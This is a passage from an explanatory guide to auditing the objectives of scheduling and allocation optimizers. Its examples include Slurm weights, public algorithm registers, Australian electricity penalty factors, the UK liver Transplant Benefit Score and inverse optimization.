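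Purchased systems are easy to miss in an inventory. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports on two studies by the Dutch government's audit service, which found that five of ten national bodies had no process for registering algorithms they had bought. Once the auditor has found a purchased system, they can export its active settings and compare them with the vendor's defaults. If they are identical, probably nobody at the organization chose the settings.

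Spreadsheets are the easiest optimizers to miss because no supplier invoices for them. A column that multiplies urgency by 3 and adds the number of weeks waited is an objective function, even if only one clerk knows about it.

Each system then gets an entry in the inventory. For the home-visit service it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which of the day's 40 requests get a visit and which wait |
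| People affected | 30 people a day in Town, 10 in Valley, and the crews |
| Owner | Operations manager |
| Weights, who set them and when | 1 for a late visit in either place; the analyst, before the service took over Valley |
| Who may change them | Anyone with an administrator's login |
| Override rate | 14 of 700 planned visits last month (2%) |
| Last review | None |

An auditor could report three problems from this entry alone: the weights are older than the service's work in Valley, too many people can change them, and nobody has reviewed them. A blank field is also worth reporting, particularly if nobody can name the owner. One of the Dutch bodies assigns responsibility for each algorithm separately, as well as for the organization as a whole. According to Gemeente.nu, this takes more work but brings accountability closer to the people who use the system.

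### Slurm weights as policy

Slurm, a scheduler for shared research computers, is a good example of policy set in a configuration file. It ranks waiting jobs by a weighted sum of factors, including age, which is how long the job has waited, and fairshare, which favours people who have used the machine little in recent weeks. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026) lists the settings of a French physics centre, which gives age a weight of 1,500 and fairshare a weight of 1,000. The age factor rises from 0 to 1 over a job's first four days in the queue. Fairshare also ranges from 0 to 1 and is below 0.5 for people who have used more than their share, as *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026) explains for another French machine, Jean Zay.

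A day of waiting is therefore worth 375 points. Someone with no recent use has a fairshare factor of 1 and starts 500 points ahead of someone who has used exactly their share. In the first four days, the newcomer's job ranks above any job that the regular user submitted less than 32 hours earlier. If an administrator raised the age weight from 1,500 to 3,000, the head start would shrink to 16 hours. A committee of scientists could easily debate whether newcomers deserve a 32-hour head start, but few members would have an opinion on "PriorityWeightAge = 1500".

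The weights don't explain every delay. On Jean Zay, people who submit many jobs at once wait longer, and the paper on that machine argues that fairshare is unlikely to be the main cause. Leaving out a setting also has consequences. *Analyzing the HCP Datasets using GPUs* (2019) describes a cluster whose operators moved to Slurm without setting usage limits, after which one brain-imaging team's jobs overwhelmed it. The operators then raised the priority of people who hadn't used the cluster in the past month and capped each user at roughly 15% of the computing capacity. But the paper suggests that with caps from the start, the team might have given up on its project, and the support staff might never have learned what the team needed.

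*FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a proposed roadmap for sharing research computers across the UK, is the most direct treatment of these weights as policy. Its interviewees and survey respondents disagreed about what "fair" meant. Some meant scientific merit, and others meant equal access, national priorities or access in proportion to funding.

The team then simulated a machine with 38,400 processor cores and a queue of 7,000 synthetic jobs, modelled on records from Anvil, a computer at Purdue University. A search program tried many combinations of weights for age, fairshare, job size and service tier. It scored each combination on utilization (the share of processor time in use), average wait, average slowdown (the time from submission to completion divided by running time) and the gap in slowdown between the worst- and best-treated accounts.

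No combination was best on all four measures. The one with the highest utilization, 87.4%, also had the smallest gap between accounts, at 552, but its average wait was 380 minutes. Another cut the wait to 342 minutes and the slowdown from 13.3 to 8.6, while lowering utilization by only 0.3 percentage points and widening the gap to 565. An operator who cares mostly about utilization would choose the first combination, but most people waiting in the queue would probably prefer the second.

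These results come from single runs on invented workloads, because the team could not obtain job records from any UK facility on workable terms. The difference between 552 and 565 could easily be chance, but the drop in slowdown is large enough to take more seriously. Zachariadis and colleagues also ran searches that pursued one goal at a time, and concluded that doing so damages the other goals unnoticed. The evidence for this is weaker, because the weights found by the search for low slowdown beat those found by the search for high utilization on every measure, including utilization (91.9% against 91.4%). The utilization search had therefore missed a better answer, and its poor results on the other goals don't show how much high utilization must worsen them.

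Zachariadis and colleagues recommend keeping the existing schedulers and publishing guidance on which weights suit which goals. They estimate that this would take nine months and about £45,000. Their simulations support keeping Slurm. On a busy queue, the average wait was 113 minutes when jobs were served in order of arrival and 83 minutes under a tuned rule, about the same as in a benchmark where every job was known in advance. But a simple rule based on job size gave an average wait of 81 minutes and a smaller gap between accounts than the tuned rule, so a facility might not need much tuning. Operators could learn from the guidance what each choice does, but administrators would still make the choice, since users don't set the weights.

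### Ranking the systems for audit

An organization that searches properly will probably find more systems than it can audit in a year. It can set aside those with enough capacity to serve everyone. With 50 crew-hours, for example, the home-visit service could serve all 40 people under any positive weights. In the FAIR-Compute simulations that replayed Anvil's real, much quieter workload, average waits were 2 to 5 minutes under every rule. But the gap between accounts was still 6.8 under one rule and 50.1 under another, so the auditor should check the worst-treated group before dropping a system from the list.

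The remaining systems can be scored from 1 to 3 on five factors:

- People affected in a year: 1 for fewer than 100, 2 for 100 to 1,000, 3 for more.
- Severity for the worst-treated person: 1 for inconvenience, 2 for lost pay or a harmless delay in treatment, 3 for danger to health or livelihood.
- Reversibility: 1 if tomorrow's plan can put things right, 2 if recovery is slow or costly, 3 if nothing can undo the harm.
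- Exit: 1 if people can easily go elsewhere, 2 if they can at some cost, 3 if there is nowhere else.
- Drift from first use: 1 for none, 2 for new places or groups of people, 3 for a new purpose.

Drift is one of the criteria for choosing what to audit first because approving a system for one use does little to show that it is suitable for another. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits agency has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. But colleagues who investigate abuse could also read the advisers' notes, and the Court of Audit warned in May 2025 that the agency might use parents' disclosures for fraud control, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

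Suppose the home-visit service belongs to a larger health organization with two other optimizers. One plans deliveries of gloves and dressings to clinics. The other is a spreadsheet that ranks patients waiting to borrow one of 20 home oxygen machines. A technician wrote it to schedule maintenance, and staff later began using it to choose patients.

| System | Yearly budget | People | Severity | Reversibility | Exit | Drift | Total |
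|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-visit scheduler | $2 million | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Oxygen spreadsheet | $80,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Clinic deliveries | $30 million | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

A ranking by money alone would put the glove deliveries first and the oxygen spreadsheet last. If the organization can afford one audit a year, the auditor would not open the spreadsheet until the third year. Because 1% of the delivery budget is worth more than the whole oxygen programme, that order makes sense for an auditor looking for savings, but much less sense for one looking for harm to patients.

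The total is itself a weighted sum with every weight set to 1, so someone should approve those weights and test how much the ranking depends on them. Doubling any one factor leaves the deliveries last, but the order of the other two is less secure. Leaving out the count of people puts the spreadsheet ahead by 11 to 10, and doubling reversibility ties the two at 15. An organization that doesn't want headcount to outweigh irreversible harm can start with every system that scores 3 on both severity and reversibility, which would put the spreadsheet first.

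### Public registers in Britain and the Netherlands

Governments have begun to publish their own inventories. The UK's central departments must describe certain tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to *Government Departments*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Murray, 2026). This is close to a search by decision, and a scheduler could qualify. Hospitals and local councils are exempt because *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector to take part. The guidance also lets organizations withhold details that could harm someone's commercial interests or help people game a process, and either reason could keep a vendor's weights out of a record.

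The British register grew from 59 records in May 2025 (Data in Government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025) to 125 by April 2026 (*Designing transparency for government AI*). The government met its target of publishing records for all the relevant tools that departments had identified by March 2025. But a department could meet that target without recording a scheduler it had not identified.

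The Dutch register is much larger. Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) counted 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July. The totals are hard to compare because the Dutch figure includes municipalities, and about half of the entries are in the "other" category, which ranks below high-risk AI and "impactful" algorithms. Coverage is thin in some services where scheduling is important. Only 6 of the 25 safety regions, which run the fire brigades, and 2 of the 25 regional health services had published anything.

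Both registers record what a tool is for, but an auditor of objectives needs to know more. "To see as many patients as possible on time" accurately describes the purpose of the Town and Valley optimizer, but it doesn't reveal that all the waiting falls on Valley. The Dutch form has a field for trade-offs, where an organization could disclose this. Gemeente.nu reports that when the audit service checked 37 entries from ten national bodies, that field listed almost only advantages. The administrative fields were nearly always in order, but the field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.

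The audit service's other study examined algorithm management in eight organizations and found measurable indicators that matched the algorithm's purpose in only two cases. *Working in the open*, from Britain's Government Digital Service, describes a March 2026 evaluation of how much the records improve public understanding and trust. Trust is a poor test of a register because an entry that lists only advantages might well increase trust.

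In December 2024, the Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* called the promise of a complete Dutch algorithm register in 2025 unachievable. The promise was not kept. Dagblad010 reports that the benefits agency's algorithm for finding parents was still missing from the register in December 2026, a year and a half after the Court of Audit had criticized it.

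## Writing down what the optimizer trades for what

An organization can disclose a trade-off in a register only after someone has worked out what it is. A manager who reads "distance 0.50, lateness 20" in a configuration file can't judge whether those are good numbers, but could quickly form an opinion on whether a patient should wait to spare a nurse a 41-kilometre detour. The auditor's task is to translate the weights into concrete choices like this one, so that someone can approve or reject them. Without access to the code or the settings, the auditor has to infer the weights from past decisions, which is harder and less certain.

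### From weights to trade-off rates

The auditor starts by listing every term in the objective with its unit and weight, followed by the penalties, the hard constraints, the period the software plans for and the rule for breaking ties. Suppose the home-visit service now uses a fuller objective than a count of late visits. Its nurses see every patient by the end of the day, but a visit is late if the nurse arrives after the agreed time, and arriving on time sometimes takes a longer route. The software plans one day at a time, breaks ties by patient number and minimizes the sum of these charges:

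| Term | Charge | Amount that costs as much as one late visit |
|---|---|---|
| Late visit | 20 per visit | 1 visit |
| Driving | 0.50 per kilometre | 40 kilometres |
| Overtime | 0.25 per minute | 80 minutes |
| Nurse the patient doesn't know | 4 per visit | 5 visits |
| Nurse without a required certificate | 100,000 per visit | 0.0002 visits |

The last column contains trade-off rates, meaning how much of one thing the optimizer gives up to gain one unit of another. The auditor calculates each rate by dividing one weight by another. A late visit has a weight of 20 and a kilometre has a weight of 0.50, so the software will send a nurse up to 40 extra kilometres (20 ÷ 0.50) to avoid a late visit. Only the ratios affect the plan, because doubling every weight would double every score and the software would still choose the same schedule. It therefore makes more sense for a manager to approve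 the rates than the weights.

Some charges grow faster than the thing they measure, so the rate depends on where the auditor computes it. If the service charged 0.02 times the square of the minutes late, one more minute would add about 0.40 for a patient who had already waited 10 minutes and about 2.40 for one who had waited an hour. The 0.40 is less than the charge for one kilometre of driving, and the 2.40 is almost the charge for five. The flat charge of 20 for a late visit is the same whether the nurse is five minutes or five hours late, so the software would make one patient wait five hours to save two others from waiting five minutes.

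A hard constraint has no weight, but an auditor can measure its effect by relaxing the limit by one unit, running the software again and noting how much the best score improves. This improvement is called the shadow price. In the Town and Valley example, where crews have 40 hours a day and five Valley patients wait, each extra crew-hour is worth half a late visit. If an hour costs the service $60, preventing one late visit costs $120. The shadow price stays the same for the first ten extra hours, then falls to zero because no patients are left waiting.

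The auditor should then check the rates by experiment, because terms can overlap. Suppose the auditor invents a patient who needs a 30-kilometre detour, and the software leaves that patient's visit late even though the detour is under the 40-kilometre limit. The nurse was probably already at the end of a shift, and the limit applies only to nurses with time to spare. If each kilometre takes 1.5 minutes, it also adds 0.375 in overtime for this nurse, which raises the total penalty to 0.875 per kilometre and reduces the longest acceptable detour to about 23 kilometres.

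The last step is to list what is missing. Anything without a term has a weight of zero, so the software will impose any amount of it to save a single kilometre. Complaints are a good place to look for missing terms, and so are the changes that dispatchers make by hand, since people often correct a plan for reasons the objective leaves out. At the home-visit service the list would include the urgency of the visit and whether the same patient was late yesterday. The auditor can now give the manager something to sign or refuse:

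> We let a patient wait rather than send a nurse more than 40 kilometres out of the way, or 23 kilometres if the nurse is on overtime. We would rather send four patients a nurse they don't know than make one patient wait. We give an insulin injection and a routine check-up the same priority. We don't take into account how often a patient has waited before.

### Scales and penalties

Weights are comparable only if the terms are on comparable scales. An auditor who checks the units will catch a mix of seconds and minutes, but can more easily miss a scale that changes. Some software divides each term by its largest possible value before weighting it, so that every term lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the service gives late visits and driving equal weights, with maximums of 40 visits and 2,000 kilometres. One late visit then counts as much as 50 kilometres. If the service expands and the maximum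 for driving rises to 4,000 kilometres, a late visit counts as much as 100 kilometres, even though the weights are the same.

The penalty for assigning an uncertified nurse is 100,000, so the software would do it only to prevent more than 5,000 late visits. The service makes 40 visits a day, so the penalty acts as an absolute rule. That is surely right if the certificate is a nursing licence. If it is for an annual refresher course that a nurse missed by a day, a manager might prefer a penalty low enough that preventing late visits could outweigh it.

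Large penalties can also make the rest of the plan worse if the solver stops within some percentage of the best possible score. If no certified nurse is available for three of the day's visits, the score is at least 300,000, so a tolerance of 0.1% is at least 300 points. The software could then return a plan with 15 unnecessary late visits and correctly report that it is within 0.1% of the optimum.

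Unusually, anyone can work out the trade-off rates in Australia's electricity market, because the market operator, AEMO, publishes its penalty factors. In the 2024 schedule, the factor is 360 for breaching equipment limits and 150 for cutting off customers, so the software will cut off up to 2.4 megawatts of customers' demand to avoid breaching a limit by 1 megawatt.

This makes the published order of sacrifices less absolute than it looks. Suppose the only way to relieve an overloaded line is to turn down a distant power station, each megawatt turned down takes 0.4 megawatts off the line, and no other station can make up the lost supply. To remove 1 megawatt of overload, the software would have to cut off 2.5 megawatts of customer demand. The penalty for that would be 375, compared with 360 for the overload, so the software would leave the line overloaded. An auditor can't work this out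 from the factors alone and also has to know how much of one sacrifice it takes to avoid the other.

AEMO chooses the factors, but the Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the market's rules, is responsible for the price cap that multiplies them. A higher cap raises every penalty in proportion, so the trade-offs between them stay the same. With a cap of $20,000 per megawatt-hour, the penalty for cutting off a megawatt of customers would be $3 million. The factor only sets the customers' place in the order, so this penalty is not an estimate of the harm a blackout does. The ratio of 2.4 applies to the 2024 schedule and needs recalculating whenever AEMO changes the factors, as it did in September 2025.

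### Horizons and proxies

A trade-off that seems reasonable for one day can be unacceptable over a year. If a nurse would always have to drive 45 extra kilometres to reach a patient on time, the penalty is 22.50 for the detour and 20 for a late visit, so the patient waits every day for as long as the service uses these weights. Raising the lateness penalty by 5 for each consecutive day the visit has already been late would bring the nurse on time on the second day, but software that plans each day with no record of the day before can't do this. A manager who approves the 40-kilometre rule should know that the same patient may wait each time.

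An optimizer that uses a proxy can apply a trade-off rate that appears nowhere in its code. An auditor can find the rate by comparing people with equal scores on whatever the organization says it cares about. Obermeyer and colleagues did this in 2019 with the American algorithm that used predicted cost in place of medical need. Written as a policy, their result means that a Black patient had to have about one more chronic condition than a White patient to get the same extra help. Few executives would approve that policy in writing, but a health system that enrolled patients by this score was in effect following it. An auditor with only the software could not have found it, because the comparison also requires medical records.

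Lists of inputs are a poor guide to this kind of problem. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the quantity an algorithm predicts often matters more for fairness than the data it uses, though public explanations tend to focus on the data. Their example combines a proxy with a short horizon.

### The UK liver score

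Until March 2018, British hospitals received donated livers by region and gave them to the patients on their own lists who seemed to need them most. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs in the UK, then began to offer many of them to named patients on a national list. It expected the change to increase the life-years gained from transplants and to reduce deaths on the waiting list (*National Liver Offering Scheme*). These aims can conflict because a younger patient usually has more years to gain, even when an older one is closer to death.

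The scheme ranks most adults by a Transplant Benefit Score, which is their predicted survival with the liver on offer minus their predicted survival without a transplant. Both predictions stop at five years. If T₁ is how long a patient would live with the transplant and T₀ how long without it, then

score = expected value of min(T₁, 5 years) − expected value of min(T₀, 5 years),

where "min" means that the formula counts a survival of 20 years as 5. The result is in days, and five years is 1,826 days.

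The current rules are in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). They list 16 characteristics of the patient and 6 of the donor that enter the score, including the patient's age, blood tests and type of disease. An auditor could turn them into a statement like this:

> We offer the liver to the patient we expect to gain the most days of life over the next five years. We don't count days after that. A day of severe illness counts as much as a day of good health, and we give no credit for time already spent waiting. We consider only patients within 20 kilograms of the donor's weight. We reserve one liver in ten, chosen at random, for patients whose conditions the score doesn't suit, and offer it to whichever of them has waited longest. If two scores are equal to five decimal places, the patient with the lower registration number comes first.

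This leaves out the rules on blood groups and the several groups who come before the ranked list, such as patients in immediate danger. The scheme applies only to livers from donors who were declared brain-dead. Hospitals still choose who receives livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped. In the scheme's first 90 months, named offers to patients ranked by the score accounted for 2,389 of the UK's 6,623 liver transplants, a little over a third.

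The reserved tenth is for "variant syndromes", conditions such as unbearable itching that can justify a transplant without an immediate risk of death. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 491 of the 4,910 livers that reached this stage outside the first wave of the pandemic went to the variant list, so the random draw has worked as specified. This result doesn't show whether one in ten is the right share. The agency bases that figure on the proportion of people joining the list who have these conditions.

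### Five years and the younger patient

A modelling study published in 2024 examined how the score treats age. The researchers took the records of 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease who had attended Scotland's transplant unit and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, added some synthetic data, and calculated what each would score. The older and younger groups had the same median severity of disease on the standard British scale, but very different scores:

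| Median, in days | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

(The scores don't exactly equal the differences between the rows above, because the median of a difference is not generally the difference between the medians.) The two groups' scores overlapped little. Three quarters of the younger patients scored below 1,095, and three quarters of the older ones scored above 1,116. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even when their disease was too mild to qualify for the list, while many younger ones needed disease in the most urgent range to do so.

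Almost all of the gap comes from the first row. Predicted survival without a transplant is 598 days longer for the younger patients, and the formula subtracts those days from their scores. Predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days between the groups, because most patients of any age survive for five years after the operation and the formula ignores any later years. A 30-year-old who might live another 40 years gets no more credit than a 65-year-old who might live another 15. Even if the median younger patient were guaranteed to survive all five years, their score would be only 1,826 − 861 = 965, too low to catch up.

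Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, even though the agency had presented survival after transplant as the main reason to replace the old system. They also report that a patient group objected to the five-year cut-off in 2015, three years before the scheme began, arguing that it would underestimate how much younger people stood to gain. The designers had chosen five years because those data were readily available.

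In April 2025, seven patient groups asked for more weight on the years after the fifth. Their joint response to a review of the scheme, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), also asked the agency to reconsider the weighting of age and to count quality of life. A longer horizon would give the later years more weight, but a modest extension might change very little. In a simplified example where both patients' futures are certain, a 65-year-old would live 9 months without a transplant and 12 years with it, and a 35-year-old would live 3 years without and 30 years with. The transplant would add 11.25 years to the older patient's life and 27 to the younger patient's. With a five-year cut-off, the gains are 4.25 and 2 years, so the older patient gets the liver. With a ten-year cut-off they are 9.25 and 7, so the gap is the same. The younger patient comes first only if the cut-off is longer than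 14.25 years. Real predictions are averages over many possible futures, so a longer horizon would start to help younger patients sooner than this, but ten years might still not be enough.

The data become sparse long before then. A methods paper from November 2021, also called *National Liver Offering Scheme*, notes that few patients are still waiting after two years, because most have had a transplant, died or left the list. The agency's statisticians had to use other registries to help estimate the later part of the waiting-list curve. Records from the first two years are also hard to interpret. Under the old system, patients tended to receive a liver when their risk of death was high, so their waiting-list records ended just when they would have been most informative about survival without a transplant. The 2024 study warns that such biases may make the predicted benefits inaccurate. The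 younger patients' 861 days may therefore be wrong, and a longer horizon wouldn't correct that.

A patient can discover the effect of age without understanding any of this. Narayanan and colleagues recount a *Financial Times* investigation about Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old. The health service had repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand the score, but she found a web calculator, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, that showed her how it treated younger people. An auditor can run much the same experiment with invented patients.

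### The patients with cancer

The same kind of experiment exposed a second problem. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, simulated patients with chronic liver disease and then added liver cancer. This lowered the patients' chance of an offer, because the algorithm predicted that cancer would lengthen their survival without a transplant. The effect was a factor of about 2.1 for a small tumour and 1.5 for a large one.

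The scheme favored patients without cancer, although no weight in its formula rewarded them for not having it. It used one set of models for patients with cancer and another for everyone else, then ranked all of them on one list. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other respects, and point out that nobody could have seen the problem by reading either set of coefficients. It appears only when someone runs the same patient through both sets of models.

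The two sets of models also measured survival relative to different reference years, 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. The software treated everyone who joined the list after 2012 as if they had joined in the reference year. The methods paper reports that predicted survival "varied greatly" with the year chosen. A later results paper from NHS Blood and Transplant found no consistent trend across the years within either group, or between them. The choice of reference year could move cancer patients up or down the list relative to everyone else. This is another case of mismatched scales, and checking the units would not catch it.

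Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. They were also 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or become too ill. That ratio doesn't prove much by itself, since cancer patients might have done worse under any scheme. The simulation is better evidence against the score because it changes only the patient's cancer.

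The agency's monitoring committee had noticed how few named offers these patients received, and in November 2019 the scheme's advisory group agreed to set up a working group. The working group compared 14 simulations with real patients' outcomes in the scheme's first full financial year. New estimates came into use on 4 October 2022, almost three years after the advisory group's decision. In their response of April 2025, the patient groups were still asking whether the correction had worked.

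### Results and revisions

The defence of the score is that fewer people died waiting. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, reports that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years, that patients lived longer from the day they joined the list, and that survival after transplant did not get worse. The modelling study that criticized the score also reports that death rates became equal across ages after its introduction. People who think a liver scheme should above all prevent deaths on the list would consider it right that older patients scored higher, because those patients were expected to die sooner.

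This is a serious defence, but it supports the second of the scheme's aims better than the first. Fewer deaths in the short term don't show that the livers produced the most years of life. The score also may not explain all of the improvement, because it took effect together with the move from regional to national offering. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that part of the improvement came from reaching urgent patients in regions that had been short of livers.

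The later results are less impressive. The agency's 90-month review, dated October 2025, gives the share of patients who died on the list or left it because their condition had deteriorated. Within a year of joining, this share was 10% to 11% in the years before the scheme and 6% to 12% in the years since. Within two years, it was 12% to 14% before and 9% to 14% since. At least one year under the new scheme therefore had a worse one-year figure than any of the earlier years compared, although the pandemic disrupted part of the period. Survival a year after transplant has not changed significantly. These totals include every adult on the ordinary list, so we can't tell from them whether gains for one age group came at the expense of another.

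An auditor who had written down the scheme's trade-offs in 2018 would have had to revise them several times. On 11 September 2019, NHS Blood and Transplant released new rules for kidneys and pancreases that included what it calls an "unexpected and untested change" to the liver scheme. The change altered how many patients appeared as named candidates when a liver became available, and the agency removed it on 19 September. The written liver policy could have been accurate before and after those eight days but wrong during them. An auditor therefore needs to rerun the test patients through the software after every release, even one meant for a different organ.

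The 2022 update changed the estimates behind the score and dropped factors that were no longer statistically significant. On 23 May 2023, the agency also set the factor for whether the patient was in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer. The policy in force from October 2025 still lists "inpatient status" among the 16 characteristics, with no note that it has no effect for most patients, although the same table marks the type of donor as "mute", meaning it currently changes nothing. A list of inputs can evidently go out of date in a way that a list of weights would not.

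A larger revision is on the way. A committee reviewed the whole scheme in 2025, and PSC Support's *NLOS* describes its draft recommendations. (PSC, or primary sclerosing cholangitis, is a liver disease that often begins before age 40.) The committee proposed a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and clinical factors beyond the standard severity scale. It also proposed that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable, bring cancer and the variant syndromes into a single system with extra points for certain diagnoses, and give patients and doctors a tool for calculating scores.

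If Narayanan and colleagues are right that the present score mostly measures need, basing it explicitly on need would be more candid. But the new policy should state that this means no longer ranking patients by how much life a transplant adds, which was the original argument for the scheme. To include quality of life, the committee would also have to set a trade-off rate, deciding how many days of expected survival a year of constant itching is worth. PSC Support agrees with the draft that validated tools for measuring quality of life in this setting are lacking.

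The charity also objects that the agency has not made some changes to the current scheme that it agreed to more than five years ago, and wants those finished before the new design or alongside it. In December 2025 the agency's medical director for transplantation announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025) that the committee had completed its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe co-wrote the 2023 letter on cancer patients.

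## Inferring the objective from past decisions

NHS Blood and Transplant publishes the rules of its liver scheme, but auditors often have no such rules to read. A vendor may keep its weights secret, or the scheduler may be a person who has never written any down. The auditor can then infer which objectives would have made past decisions the best choices. *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization* (Gupta and Zhang, 2020) traces this technique, called inverse optimization, to 1992, when two researchers used travellers' routes to infer how undesirable each road seemed to them. The technique can rule out many objectives, but usually more than one still fits the decisions.

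### Working backwards from a schedule

The task that the optimizer itself solves is the forward problem. On day i it faces conditions uᵢ, such as the day's requests and crew-hours, and it can choose any plan x from the set S(uᵢ) of plans that are possible under those conditions. It picks the plan with the lowest score:

minimize score(w, x) = w₁C₁(x) + w₂C₂(x) + … + wₖCₖ(x), over all plans x in S(uᵢ).

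Each C is a penalized quantity in the plan, such as late visits in Town or kilometres driven, each w is its weight, and k is the number of these quantities.

In the inverse problem, the auditor knows the conditions and the plan xᵢ that the organization chose, and looks for the weights. Weights w fit the plan if

score(w, xᵢ) ≤ score(w, x) for every plan x in S(uᵢ).

Every plan that the organization could have chosen but didn't gives the auditor one inequality on the weights. Doubling all the weights doesn't affect whether the inequalities hold, so the auditor fixes one weight and measures the others against it.

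In the Town and Valley example, where a Valley visit takes twice as long as one in Town, the service makes 30 Town visits and 5 Valley visits. Suppose an auditor sees only this schedule and sets Town's weight to 1. The crews could have given up two Town visits to make one more in Valley. Because they didn't, a late Valley visit can't count for more than two late Town visits, so Valley's weight is at most 2. The crews also used their last 10 hours in Valley instead of going home, so Valley's weight is presumably above 0, but the auditor can't narrow it any further.

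The true weight is 1, which means the software counts late visits equally wherever people live. A weight of 0.01 would mean neglecting Valley, and a weight of 1.9 would count a late visit there as almost twice as bad as one in Town, yet both produce exactly the same schedule as the true weight.

Watching the service for longer doesn't help if the conditions stay the same. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) proves that when a linear problem has a unique best plan, a whole range of objectives makes that plan the best, and seeing it again never narrows the range. Unique best plans are the normal case, because if the set of possible plans is bounded and the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the best plan is unique with probability one. After a thousand identical days in Town and Valley, the auditor still couldn't rule out any weight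 up to 2. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore report the whole range along with the decision.

Other methods return a single figure, so they need a rule for choosing it. Gupta and Zhang pick the candidate closest to a reference, which represents the analyst's prior belief about the weights. That makes sense for a factory with rough cost estimates, but it can be circular in an audit. Given the same schedule, the method returns a weight of 1 for Valley if the auditor's reference is 1, so the service appears to treat everyone alike, and 0.1 if the reference is 0.1, so the service appears to neglect Valley.

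Sometimes the exact weight doesn't matter. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) shows that candidate objectives can all give the same answer to a practical question, and suggests reporting the range of answers when they don't. If the home-visit service gets 4 more crew-hours, the extra hours go to Valley under any weight between 0 and 2, and two more people there get a visit. But if the service lost half its crews and a Valley visit took only an hour, weights below 1 would put Town first and weights above 1 would put Valley first.

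### Probing the software

An auditor who can run the software doesn't have to wait for such a day. They can cut capacity to 20 crew-hours and then vary the length of a Valley visit, holding everything else fixed. Town's requests alone would fill 30 hours, so the software can never serve everyone. With the original 40 hours, it could serve everyone once a Valley visit took an hour or less, and its choices would no longer depend on the weights.

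An hour of work in Town takes 1 point of lateness off the score. If a Valley visit has weight b and takes h hours, an hour of work in Valley takes off b/h points, so Valley comes first when h is less than b. The auditor shortens the Valley visit until Valley comes first, and the visit's length in hours at that point equals Valley's weight.

| Valley's weight | Normal schedule (40 hours, 2-hour Valley visits) | Length at which Valley gains priority |
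|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30 Town, 5 Valley | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 30 Town, 5 Valley | 1 hour |
| 1.9 | 30 Town, 5 Valley | 1 hour 54 minutes |

The result is slightly imprecise because crews can't make part of a visit. With equal weights, the software schedules 20 Town visits and no Valley visits when a Valley visit takes 61 minutes. At 54 minutes, it schedules all 10 Valley visits and 11 Town visits. Between 54 and 60 minutes, several plans tie. The auditor can conclude from the results at 61 and 54 minutes that the weight is between 0.9 and 1.1, which rules out neglect.

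The auditor can run this experiment without the source code, but needs a test copy of the software with the live settings and permission to enter invented crew-hours and visit lengths. If the software calculates travel times from addresses, the auditor can move the invented patients closer instead. The weights, the tie-breaking rule and the time limit must stay the same between runs. The solver also needs enough time to get close to the best plan, or the auditor may mistake the result of a poor search for an effect of the objective.

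An outsider who has only the records must wait for conditions to change on their own. Suppose the crews cut a Valley visit to 1 hour 40 minutes, and the service then makes 30 Town visits and 6 in Valley. The upper limit on Valley's weight falls from 2 to 1.67. A snowy week in which each Valley visit takes 2.5 hours adds nothing, because a schedule that puts Town first would then fit any weight up to 2.5. As *Deciding When to Decide* explains, the remaining candidates are those that fit under every set of conditions, so new conditions can narrow the range but never widen it. This holds only if the weights haven't changed.

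When there are many unknown weights, choosing tests carefully can reduce the number needed. Gupta and Zhang pick each new test to rule out as many of the remaining candidates as possible. They tried this on simulated shoppers, inferring their preferences from what they bought at different prices. Fewer than 50 chosen tests matched the accuracy of 100 random ones. The simulated shoppers maximized a simple formula, with some added noise. We can't assume that real shoppers do this, but it is a fair description of a scheduler.

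### Allowing for imperfect plans

Dispatchers make mistakes and solvers stop early, so there may be no weights that fit every past plan. The auditor can then look for the weights under which the plans come closest to being optimal. The suboptimality loss measures how far one day's plan falls short:

lossᵢ(w) = score(w, xᵢ) − the lowest score(w, x) of any plan x in S(uᵢ).

The loss is zero if the plan was the best possible under those weights, and positive otherwise. The auditor adds up the losses for all the days and chooses the weights with the smallest total.

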